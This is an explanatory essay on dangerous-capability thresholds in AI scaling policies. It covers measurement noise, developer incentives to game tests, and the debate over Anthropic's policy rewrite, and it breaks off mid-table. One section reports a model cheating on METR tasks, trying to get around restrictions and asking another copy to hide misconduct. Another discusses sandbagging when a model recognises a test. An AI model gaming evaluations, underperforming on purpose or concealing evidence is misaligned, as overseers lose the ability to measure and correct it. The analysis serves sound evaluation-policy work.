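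$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^b},$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's chance of success and $b$ sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At $t = H$ the chance is exactly one half, so $H$ is called the 50 per cent time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Thresholds at 10 hours and 40 hours, roughly a working week, would both fall inside that interval. From this measurement alone, nobody could say with confidence that the model was above 10 hours or below 40.

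METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and a very capable model fails too few. METR would need longer tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones, and someone would have to spend several working days on each new task to establish how long it takes. An alert line is easier to use than the threshold itself because it can be set in the range where the test still works. A developer could promise to begin preparing at 8 hours even if it had no reliable way of telling when a model had reached 40.

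The time horizon also has biases that a wider interval would not show. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts take, because the people it hires know less about each task than people who do similar work in their jobs. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work. In March 2026, it corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its measurements. Such errors can shift many models' results at once, so comparing models would not necessarily reveal them.

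### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends in part on whether AI progress has reached twice its normal pace. Anthropic measures this in its own work, and it has to estimate the normal pace.

The result is very sensitive to that estimate. If effective resources normally grow 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, the factor of 1.97 that Zinner reports from METR's calculation is just short of doubling. If the normal figure were 8.7, the same growth would be double the normal pace. An error of about 3 per cent in a quantity that nobody can observe would move the company across its threshold.

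Researchers' own impressions are not accurate enough to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. One was that the most reassuring answer available was that replacement within three months was less than 50 per cent likely. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 per cent.

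Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the participants believed the model had met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. It also criticised the wording, which asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Asking 160 people instead of 16 would have reduced the noise but not fixed these problems.

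METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. So Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, though its main measurement could not support it.

Self-reports can also err in the other direction. A November 2025 post by wunan on the forum LessWrong quotes comments by Hjalmar Wijk on a survey of people at Anthropic who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily. Their median estimate was that it had doubled their output, and their mean estimate was that it had more than tripled it. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. One survey may therefore have understated the models' usefulness and the other overstated it. A developer that doesn't know the direction of a bias can't correct for it by moving its alert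 line.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) described how such uncertainty affected its policy. It had expected its thresholds to mark clear moments when it could show governments and other companies that a danger had arrived. Instead, its models came close to a threshold and it could not tell whether they had passed it, which it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

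Easy tests produce this zone because failing one is more informative than passing it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. It gives the model a quiz that 95 per cent of dangerous models would pass, but so would 60 per cent of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 3 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28 per cent. As models improve, nearly all the harmless ones will pass too, and a pass will leave the estimate at about 20 per cent.

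To leave the zone, a developer needs a test that dangerous models pass and harmless ones fail. For biological weapons, that test would be something like the laboratory trial, which has a small sample and takes a long time. Anthropic reports that it supported an extensive laboratory trial and that the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A new model can therefore enter the zone before researchers have determined whether the previous one is dangerous.

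A developer in the zone has to decide what to do without knowing whether its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic was still deciding this way when it treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones.

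In effect, these companies moved the threshold from "the model is dangerous" to "we cannot show that the model is safe". This avoids many misses and is practical while the promised response is a filter that inconveniences few customers. The approach would be much harder to sustain if the response were a long pause, because a developer might go years without being able to show that its model is safe. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, which later contributed to its decision to change the policy.

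Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Bank capital, an accurate trigger that came too late

American bank regulators have worked with fixed thresholds for much longer. Since 1991, federal law has required them to take "prompt corrective action" when a bank runs short of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. A bank whose capital falls below 8 per cent of its assets, weighted by risk, must produce a plan to restore it. If its tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, falls to 2 per cent of its total assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days. Congress wanted to stop regulators from waiting too long, as they had in the savings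 and loan crisis of the 1980s.

The rule got its first severe test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that 569 banks fell below the 8 per cent line or one of its equivalents between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and only 30 were open and off the regulators' list of problem banks at the end of that period. Only 25 banks failed without crossing a line first.

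These error rates are low compared with those of the AI tests. The triggers missed about 8 per cent of the failures, and at most about 5 per cent of the alarms were false, since some of the 30 banks may have recovered because regulators stepped in. Yet each of the 270 failures cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for banks that failed without crossing a line. After GAO allowed for the banks' financial condition, the difference was still too small to distinguish from chance.

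The trouble was that loans go bad before the losses reduce a bank's capital. GAO had already called capital "a lagging indicator" in 2007. At the end of that year, well before most of the failures, bad loans made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that would later fail and 1 per cent at comparable healthy ones. Nearly half of the 270 failed within two quarters of their capital falling below the line.

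Regulators did have earlier warnings. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four-fifths had been on a watch list, typically for about 21 months before they failed. But the lists left the response to regulators' judgment, and in many cases regulators did nothing or acted only in the last days. The fixed rule did require action, but it came too late. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans, that would require early action.

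GAO recognised that lower or additional triggers would cause more false alarms, and that healthy banks might take costly and unnecessary steps to avoid them. But the law intended some of this avoidance. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told GAO that banks often held more capital than the rule required to stay clear of the thresholds. This was their impression, not a measurement, but a credible commitment should produce this kind of early change in behaviour. Unlike a voluntary safety framework, this commitment had the force of law.

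Some AI measures lag in the same way. Anthropic's doubling test tracks how much research has already sped up, so by the time the company is sure of the answer, research will have been accelerating for some time. METR suggested also watching earlier signs, such as the efficiency of training methods and how much developers spend on research.

An alert line set below the threshold is also less useful when conditions change in jumps. Examiners rated banks from 1 (best) to 5, and about two-thirds of the failed banks that GAO reviewed skipped the middle grade, usually by going from 2 to 4 in a single quarter. Similarly, one of an AI developer's models could score well below the alert line and the next could already be past the threshold.

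Bank supervisors repeated the mistake more than a decade later. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that they identified many problems at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action before both failed in March 2023. In March 2024, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring early action based on measures other than capital.

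## How do developers and models distort the reading?

The errors described so far would occur even if everyone wanted an accurate reading. But a developer facing an expensive pause has reason to want a low one. It usually chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results itself, so it can lower the reading without reporting any false numbers.

A developer can bias the reading by choosing among tests after seeing the results, even if each test has only random error. Suppose a model's true level is 62 per cent, just over a threshold of 60, and the developer has five equally respectable tests, each with a standard error of about 5 points. If it picks one test in advance, the score will be below 60 about a third of the time. If it runs all five and relies on the lowest score, that score will be below 60 nearly nine times out of ten.

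Weak elicitation is easier still, because it saves money. Testers can always try another prompt, better tools or more attempts, so somebody has to decide when to stop. If they tend to stop while the score is comfortably low, they will underestimate the model, even if they believe it has reached its limit. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its programming tools. A developer could make its model look weaker by withholding some of these.

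Models improve during training, and often again when developers connect them to better tools, so a model tested in March may score several points lower than the product customers get in June.

A developer can also change the definition of a threshold instead of the score. Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025, just before it had to meet that standard, and revised its automated-research threshold in July 2026 as it was approaching that threshold. Both changes may have been improvements, but a developer that looks for faults in a definition only when the definition is about to constrain it will tend to correct just the faults that work against its interests.

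Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic. Under the policy the company replaced in February 2026, declaring that a model had reached one of the next thresholds would have required a pause or a slowdown, which he thought could have badly damaged the company while doing the public little visible good. He felt "enormous" pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

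He had an interest in both claims, since the first helped his case for replacing the policy and the second protects his employer. Anthropic's staff survey gives each claim some support, because METR found that follow-up was selective but found no sign of strong pressure. Later, in November, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold, nine months after making the response to it much less demanding. This would make sense if the old response had discouraged such declarations, but Anthropic's models had also become more capable in the meantime.

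### When gaming is cheaper than preparing

The earlier example of a developer deciding whether to prepare shows when this pressure is greatest. The developer has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, and can either spend 30 on preparing or risk a pause that costs 100. If we add a third option, the developer can spend 10 on gaming the test, which hides a crossing 80 per cent of the time.

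If enforcement is certain, a developer that games the test pays the 10 and still has to pause if it reaches the threshold and the gaming fails. Its expected loss is

$$10 + 0.8 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 26.$$

That is less than the 30 for preparing, so the developer games the test. A dangerous model then goes ahead without safeguards 64 per cent of the time, even though nobody doubts that the enforcer would act on a crossing it saw. With honest testing, the same thing would happen if the developer thought the chance of enforcement was only 20 per cent.

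An obvious reply is to make the pause more painful. The table shows what happens if the loss doubles.

| Loss from a pause | Expected loss if the developer prepares | If it games the test | If it does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 26 | 80 |
| 200 | 30 | 42 | 160 |

When the loss is 200, preparing is the cheapest choice, so the harsher response works. Any loss above 125 would have the same effect. So would raising the cost of gaming from 10 to above 14, even if the loss stayed at 100.

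But if nobody knows how to build the required safeguards, the developer cannot prepare and must choose between the last two columns. Gaming then saves the developer 54 when the loss is 100 and 118 when it is 200. The harsher response more than doubles the reward for distorting the test and has no other effect.

Between these extremes, preparation may work only some of the time. A heavier loss favours whichever choice is less likely to end in a pause. Because gaming hides 80 per cent of crossings, increasing the loss encourages preparation only if the safeguards have a better than 80 per cent chance of being good enough. (This assumes that the developer chooses one or the other. With a large enough loss, it might prepare and keep gaming in reserve.)

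Let $a$ be the cost of gaming and $u$ the chance that it hides a crossing. With the other symbols as before, the developer prefers gaming to reliable preparation if

$$a + hq(1-u)D < c.$$

Doubt about enforcement therefore encourages developers to game the test as well as to do nothing. With a loss of 100, the developer games the test whenever it thinks enforcement is more than about 16 per cent likely, and it never prepares. With a loss of 200, it prepares only if it thinks enforcement is more than 62.5 per cent likely. Below that it games the test, unless it thinks enforcement is too unlikely to justify spending even 10.

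Karnofsky's account closely matches the bad case. He felt the pressure on risk assessment at the thresholds whose safeguards he thought Anthropic could not build in time. But for the jailbreak defences, which it could build, the policy mostly led to work on building them. The example leaves out conscience, staff who would object, and the damage if someone exposed the gaming. These all raise the real cost of gaming, which a company that values its reputation may put far above 10.

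### When acting on a signal spoils it

Economists have found that a measurement can lose its value because somebody will act on it, even if nobody tampers with it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies directors who look at their company's share price when deciding whether to replace the chief executive.

Suppose a company is worth 55 under a poor chief executive, and a replacement would add 20. The board wants to replace any chief executive under whom the company is worth less than 60, but only traders know what it is worth. If traders expect a replacement, they will pay 75 for the company. But a company worth 75 under a good chief executive also trades at 75, so a board that sees only the price cannot tell the two apart. If the board does nothing at 75, the company with the poor chief executive remains worth 55, and traders will pay only that. But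 at 55 the board would step in, which would make the company worth 75, so no price is consistent with what the board wants to do.

The board can solve this problem if it has some information of its own. If its estimate of the company's value is always off by less than 10, it can tell a value of 55 from one of 75. An estimate of 62 would be too imprecise to act on alone, but if the price is 75, the board can combine the two and conclude that the true value is 55. Bond and colleagues conclude that market prices are most useful to people who already know a good deal. A decision-maker with only moderately precise information may make the right decision, but it may also misread the market and intervene too much or too little. If its information is poor, it cannot use the price to reach the right decision.

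Central banks face a similar problem. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) examines a proposal that a central bank adjust its policy until private forecasts of inflation match its target. If forecasters trusted the bank to succeed, they would always forecast the target, and the bank could no longer learn from their forecasts what it had to do to reach it. Bernanke and Woodford found that strictly following such a rule is typically incompatible with forecasters having rational expectations, and that the bank ultimately has to rely on its own model of the economy.

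Both results depend on a forward-looking signal that accounts for the response. A capability score does not, so the problem could affect a threshold based on a forecast but not a simple test of break-ins or biology questions. Suppose a developer promises to pause if outside forecasters think there is more than a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack in the next year. If the forecasters expect the pause to work, they may put the chance at 2 per cent when the danger is greatest, and the developer will not pause. Anthropic's automated-research threshold counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. If the response were a long pause, an honest forecast of progress would have to allow for it, so the developer would need to ask what would happen if it did not respond.

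### Promising to react less

A decision-maker may get better information by committing in advance to rely on it less. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) shows that a government should sometimes commit to limit how much it relies on market prices, because relying on them more would make them less informative.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, found the same for data that people deliberately manipulate. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by what it can observe about them. Let $\eta$ be a site's true quality and $\gamma$ its owner's ability to game the ranking. If the search engine gives weight $\beta$ to the observed data $x$, owners game in proportion to that weight. In the simplest version,

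$$x = \eta + \beta\gamma.$$

The ranking uses $\beta x$, so the gaming enters it as $\beta^2\gamma$. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, and the search engine has allowed for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error in the ranking is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the loss from giving too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming.

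| Weight on the data | Average squared error | How the search engine arrives at this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | It ignores the data |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | It commits to the best weight in advance |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | It keeps adjusting to the data until no further change seems worthwhile |
| 1 | 1.00 | It trusts the data as if nobody gamed it |

Trusting the data completely is as bad as ignoring it. A search engine that learns from experience settles on giving the data a weight of 0.68, because that is the best use of the data that site owners produce in response to that weight. A weight of 0.59 would work better because owners would game less. The improvement is about 9 per cent in this example, but it can be much larger when the worst sites are also the keenest to game.

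The lower weight is hard to keep to because of the same time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Once owners respond to a weight of 0.59, the data become good enough that the search engine has an incentive to raise it to 0.74. If owners foresee this, they will go back to gaming.

The result holds only if gaming ability is hidden and differs between people. If everybody gamed equally well, the search engine could subtract the same amount from each score. Frankel and Kartik also assume that the response changes linearly with the data and that the decision-maker mainly cares about true quality. If the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability, the result can reverse. This could happen with some AI thresholds, because a model that is good at finding loopholes in a test may be dangerous for that very reason.

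A threshold responds even more abruptly than any straight line. If a pause costing 100 begins at a score of 60, a developer can avoid the whole cost by lowering its score from 61 to 59. If the cost instead rose evenly between scores of 40 and 80, the same two points would save it only 5. But a developer at 50, which had no reason to lower its score under the sharp rule, would now gain a little from each point it removed. A gradual response therefore gives more developers a reason to lower their scores, but a weaker one. Frankel and Kartik's model does not settle whether a sharp or gradual response is better for a threshold.

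### Tests for people who cheat

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, assume that cheating will occur and ask what the best test would be. Their main example is car emissions. American manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and tests some of the cars itself. Some manufacturers programmed cars to emit less during a test than on the road.

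Suppose the legal limit is 100 grams, approval is worth $1 million to a manufacturer, and each gram it conceals costs $50,000. The regulator should then set the pass mark at 80 grams. The maker of a car that emits 105 grams would have to conceal 25, which would cost $1.25 million, more than approval is worth. The maker of a car that emits 90 grams has to conceal only 10, so it does and gets approval. Every legal car passes and every illegal one fails, but only because the makers of some legal cars cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and prove that the best test must rely on it.

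Cheaper faking makes the test worse. If faking cost $25,000 a gram, the pass mark would have to be 60 grams, but the regulator cannot set it that low if no car can plausibly show less than 70. With the mark at 70, the maker of the 105-gram car could spend $875,000 on faking to get an approval worth $1 million. To remove that temptation, the regulator would have to approve one in eight such cars without any faking. This would let some illegal cars through, but otherwise all cars of this kind would pass by cheating. If faking costs nothing, no pass mark can help, and the regulator learns something only if it can detect the faking.

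Setting the threshold for a dangerous ability well below the level people fear is like setting a strict pass mark. It guards against gaming much as an alert line guards against noise. But it works only if cheating takes substantial resources, and some ways of lowering an AI score take none. Weak elicitation even saves the developer money. A stricter threshold may do little against that kind of distortion unless someone can also check how hard the testers tried.

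The model also assumes that whoever designs the test knows how hard it is to cheat and wants an accurate result. Frankel and Kartik likewise separate the decision-maker from the people who supply the data. Under a voluntary safety framework, one company can write, take and mark its own test. These results are therefore more useful to a regulator, or to a company's board dealing with its product teams, than to a developer whose management would prefer a low score.

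### The days just below the cut-off

Air pollution reports from Chinese cities provide unusually clear evidence of how officials respond to a published cut-off. In the 2000s, cities reported a daily pollution index, and a day at or below 100 counted as a "blue sky day". Local officials had an interest in reporting many such days.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, examined the cities' reports from 2001 to 2010. True pollution should vary smoothly, so days just below the cut-off should not be much more common than days just above it. About half the cities reported suspicious levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across), with a break in the figures at the cut-off. Suspicious reports were more likely on days when a false figure would have been hardest to notice.

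This pattern is strong evidence of a motive, because weather or a faulty instrument would be unlikely to cause a break at exactly 100. But it does not show how inaccurate the reports were, since a city can create a break by altering only the readings close to 100.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of the size of the distortion, using a later reform in which China began to collect the readings automatically. Because cities switched on different dates, the researchers could compare reports from just before and just after each switch, when air quality should have been much the same. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent at once and stayed higher. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the earlier figures had probably led some of them to protect themselves too little. Some of the 35 per cent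 may be due to honest faults in the old system rather than manipulation.

An AI developer near a threshold has a similar incentive but would be harder to catch this way. A city files hundreds of reports a year, while a developer tests only a few important models, so even if every developer's scores fell just short of its thresholds, there would be too few scores to show a suspicious pattern. The automatic monitor also has no simple counterpart in AI testing, because someone still has to choose the tasks and get the model to do its best.

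### Eleven hours or 270

Models can distort a reading without help from their developers. When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

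| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, the usual rule would put the model below it and the other two would put it above. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate would make GPT-5.6 Sol roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

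None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding such loopholes is part of the ability that matters for a cybersecurity threshold. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative to METR. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

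METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on the prompts in its testing software and on the exact wording of the tasks. A tester could therefore raise or lower the estimate unintentionally. A developer could make its model look safe or impressive by publishing only one of the three figures, without reporting a false number.

METR nonetheless said it did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable, but the conclusion was based on evidence other than the outside measurement, and part of that evidence came from the developer.

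OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

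Cheating of this kind raises a score, but a model could also lower its score by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when asked, score worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment shows that they can underperform selectively, but not that they choose to do so themselves.

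To do it unprompted, a model would usually have to recognise that it was being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may do better. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate.

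Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. The damage depends on how often it recognises one and how much it then holds back. Suppose a model would succeed at 70 per cent of dangerous tasks if it tried. It recognises half of them as tests, and succeeds at only 30 per cent of those. Its score will be

$$0.5 \times 70 + 0.5 \times 30 = 50 \text{ per cent}.$$

With a threshold of 60, the developer would conclude that the model was safe to release, no matter how many similar tasks it added. Cheating can produce the opposite mistake, because a model that can honestly do half the tasks and passes a fifth of the rest by cheating will score 60.

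METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open. The incidents OpenAI shared included a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions, and attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misconduct. Since OpenAI's monitoring had caught these, METR thought it would probably also catch worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking.

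METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Punishing a model for writing down bad intentions might produce a model that has none, or one that no longer writes them down. The developer would then be in the same position as Bernanke and Woodford's central bank, whose forecasts always look right because the bank uses them to set policy.

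For the same reason, METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults. A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that developers had trained models to behave better, or that the models had learned to avoid detection. METR does not think testers can tell which from a pre-release test, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

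## Should the promise bend when evidence is unclear or rivals do not follow?

A response that a developer wants to avoid gives it a reason to prepare, but also a reason to keep its readings low. Anthropic dealt with this by softening the response in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped what many had understood as a promise that, if its safeguards fell short, it would pause even if other developers did not. The change set off the most detailed public argument so far about how firm such promises should be.

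### What Anthropic changed

The old promise was never absolute, since METR's 2023 proposal included an escape clause for developers whose rivals went ahead. Holden Karnofsky quotes the clause in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his defence of the rewrite. A developer could use it only after running out of other ways to prevent the danger, and would have to admit this to its employees, its board and the government.

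Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further, as GovAI points out, by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk from all AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

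Before the February rewrite, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not follow. Now it starts with a modest set and adds the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry if its rivals adopt them too or it has a clear lead. The roadmap and risk reports partly replaced the old promise, although Anthropic states that the goals "are not hard commitments". The rewrite did not lower any safeguards already in place.

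An appendix explains how Anthropic will respond to competitors. It describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay a model, and also covers what happens if a rival introduces a clearly better safeguard. If Anthropic could match that safeguard at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic's July version adds a statement, absent in February, that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

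### The case for bending

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and create agreement about the risks. He thinks the 2023 escape clause was based on a mistaken view of the evidence, namely that a company would cross a single line early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for its warnings to persuade governments. Anthropic instead found itself in the "zone of ambiguity".

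GovAI objects that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky accepts that this could be true in some circumstances. But in the politics of early 2026, he expected that pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He also argues that a company's call for a general slowdown is more persuasive when the company is ahead of its rivals.

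One argument for bending the promise is that pausing alone would gain little if rivals continued. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity.

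How much a lone pause gains depends on what the others do. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%.$$

If one stops and the other two carry on as before, the total risk falls to about 4 per cent. The pause gains nothing only if the risk from each of the others rises by half, to 3 per cent. Anthropic argues that it might rise because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The case against pausing alone depends heavily on the size of this effect, which Anthropic's policy does not quantify.

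Third, Karnofsky argues that requirements nobody could meet distorted both Anthropic's risk assessments and its safety work. He now thinks a goal should be ambitious, achievable and likely to remain worth pursuing, and compares this to a runner who does better by chasing a personal record than a world record. Oliver Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of the rewrite, agrees that the old security goals were unachievable. He says he told Anthropic employees this for years and they dismissed him.

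Habryka thinks Anthropic should not have made the promise at all, because other people relied on it. Some told him that it was important for American companies to beat China to powerful AI. When he replied that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. An impossible promise can therefore mislead people who have no part in carrying it out.

Finally, Karnofsky expects public goals to spur work even without the threat of a pause. Missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than having to stop training, but thinks more realistic goals may make up for it. A company could still publish an easy roadmap and an empty risk report. Karnofsky replies that outsiders can compare the documents, and that a good one puts pressure on other companies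 to match it. GovAI suggests firmer commitments, such as a minimum staff or budget for each goal, which Anthropic could have promised whatever its rivals did.

### The case against

Most of the critics object that the change makes Anthropic's next promise less credible. They do not think the company should have paused just because it once said it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but argues that it must still face consequences for breaking it. He concludes that Anthropic now offers only statements of intent.

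Much of the dispute is about whether Anthropic made a binding promise. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". He cites an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted them, and called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said that he had only described where the policy's lines were, and had not claimed that they would never move. Habryka answered that people can't rely on a commitment if the company may change it at any time. He compared it to a website's owners promising never to share private messages, then rewriting the privacy policy and sharing them.

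Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but he denies that loosening a policy is dishonourable in itself. He argues that if companies expect punishment for every revision, they will be slow to admit mistakes and will promise less to begin with. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat it as sacred. He began arguing for the change in February 2025, and he offers the year it took as evidence that Anthropic cannot revise its policy on a whim.

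The timing supports both sides. Anthropic made the change before declaring that any model had reached the most demanding thresholds, and Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal. But one threshold was already close. In the same month, Anthropic was using its staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The rewrite removed that threshold, along with Anthropic's promise to make a full case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already made a similar complaint when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025.

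Ruben Bloom, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 not to worry because the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, he says, they pointed to the scaling policy instead. The evidence for the earlier promise is mostly private, as Habryka acknowledges, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how the political environment would develop and is working out which firm commitments are most useful now. Habryka replies that a commitment isn't firm if the company is still experimenting with it.

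Flexibility also leaves room for motivated reasoning. Mowshowitz fears that "you should see one of the other guys" will become an excuse for going ahead with almost anything. Anthropic's main safeguard is that its board and trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on that argument. Karnofsky grants that vague policies make self-serving arguments easier, but rigid ones don't prevent them. Under the old policy, the temptation was to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold. Anthropic can now admit that it has, but the temptation is to conclude that the benefits justify the risk. Outsiders can at least partly test a claim about capability, but a judgment about benefits is much harder to disprove.

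GovAI thinks Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. GovAI prefers the last, partly because using the clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its own contribution to the total risk was small. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at real cost.

### An exception with a price

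Economists have studied this choice in central banking, where a strict rule prevents a bank from causing inflation for short-term gain but also stops it from responding to a crisis. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) considers a government that hands policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, overruling is not worth the penalty, so the banker can be strict. In a severe crisis, the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. Lohmann finds that this arrangement works better than either a rigid rule or free choice, as long as the penalty is above zero but not so large that the government would never overrule the banker.

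The earlier example shows why the size of the cost matters. The developer has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, and preparing costs it 30. Suppose that a pause normally costs it 100, but that one time in ten a reckless rival is about to overtake it, and a pause would then cost it 400 and also make the world less safe. The developer may skip the pause if it pays a penalty.

| Penalty for skipping the pause | Expected loss if unprepared | Does it prepare? | Without working safeguards in normal times | Without working safeguards in an emergency |
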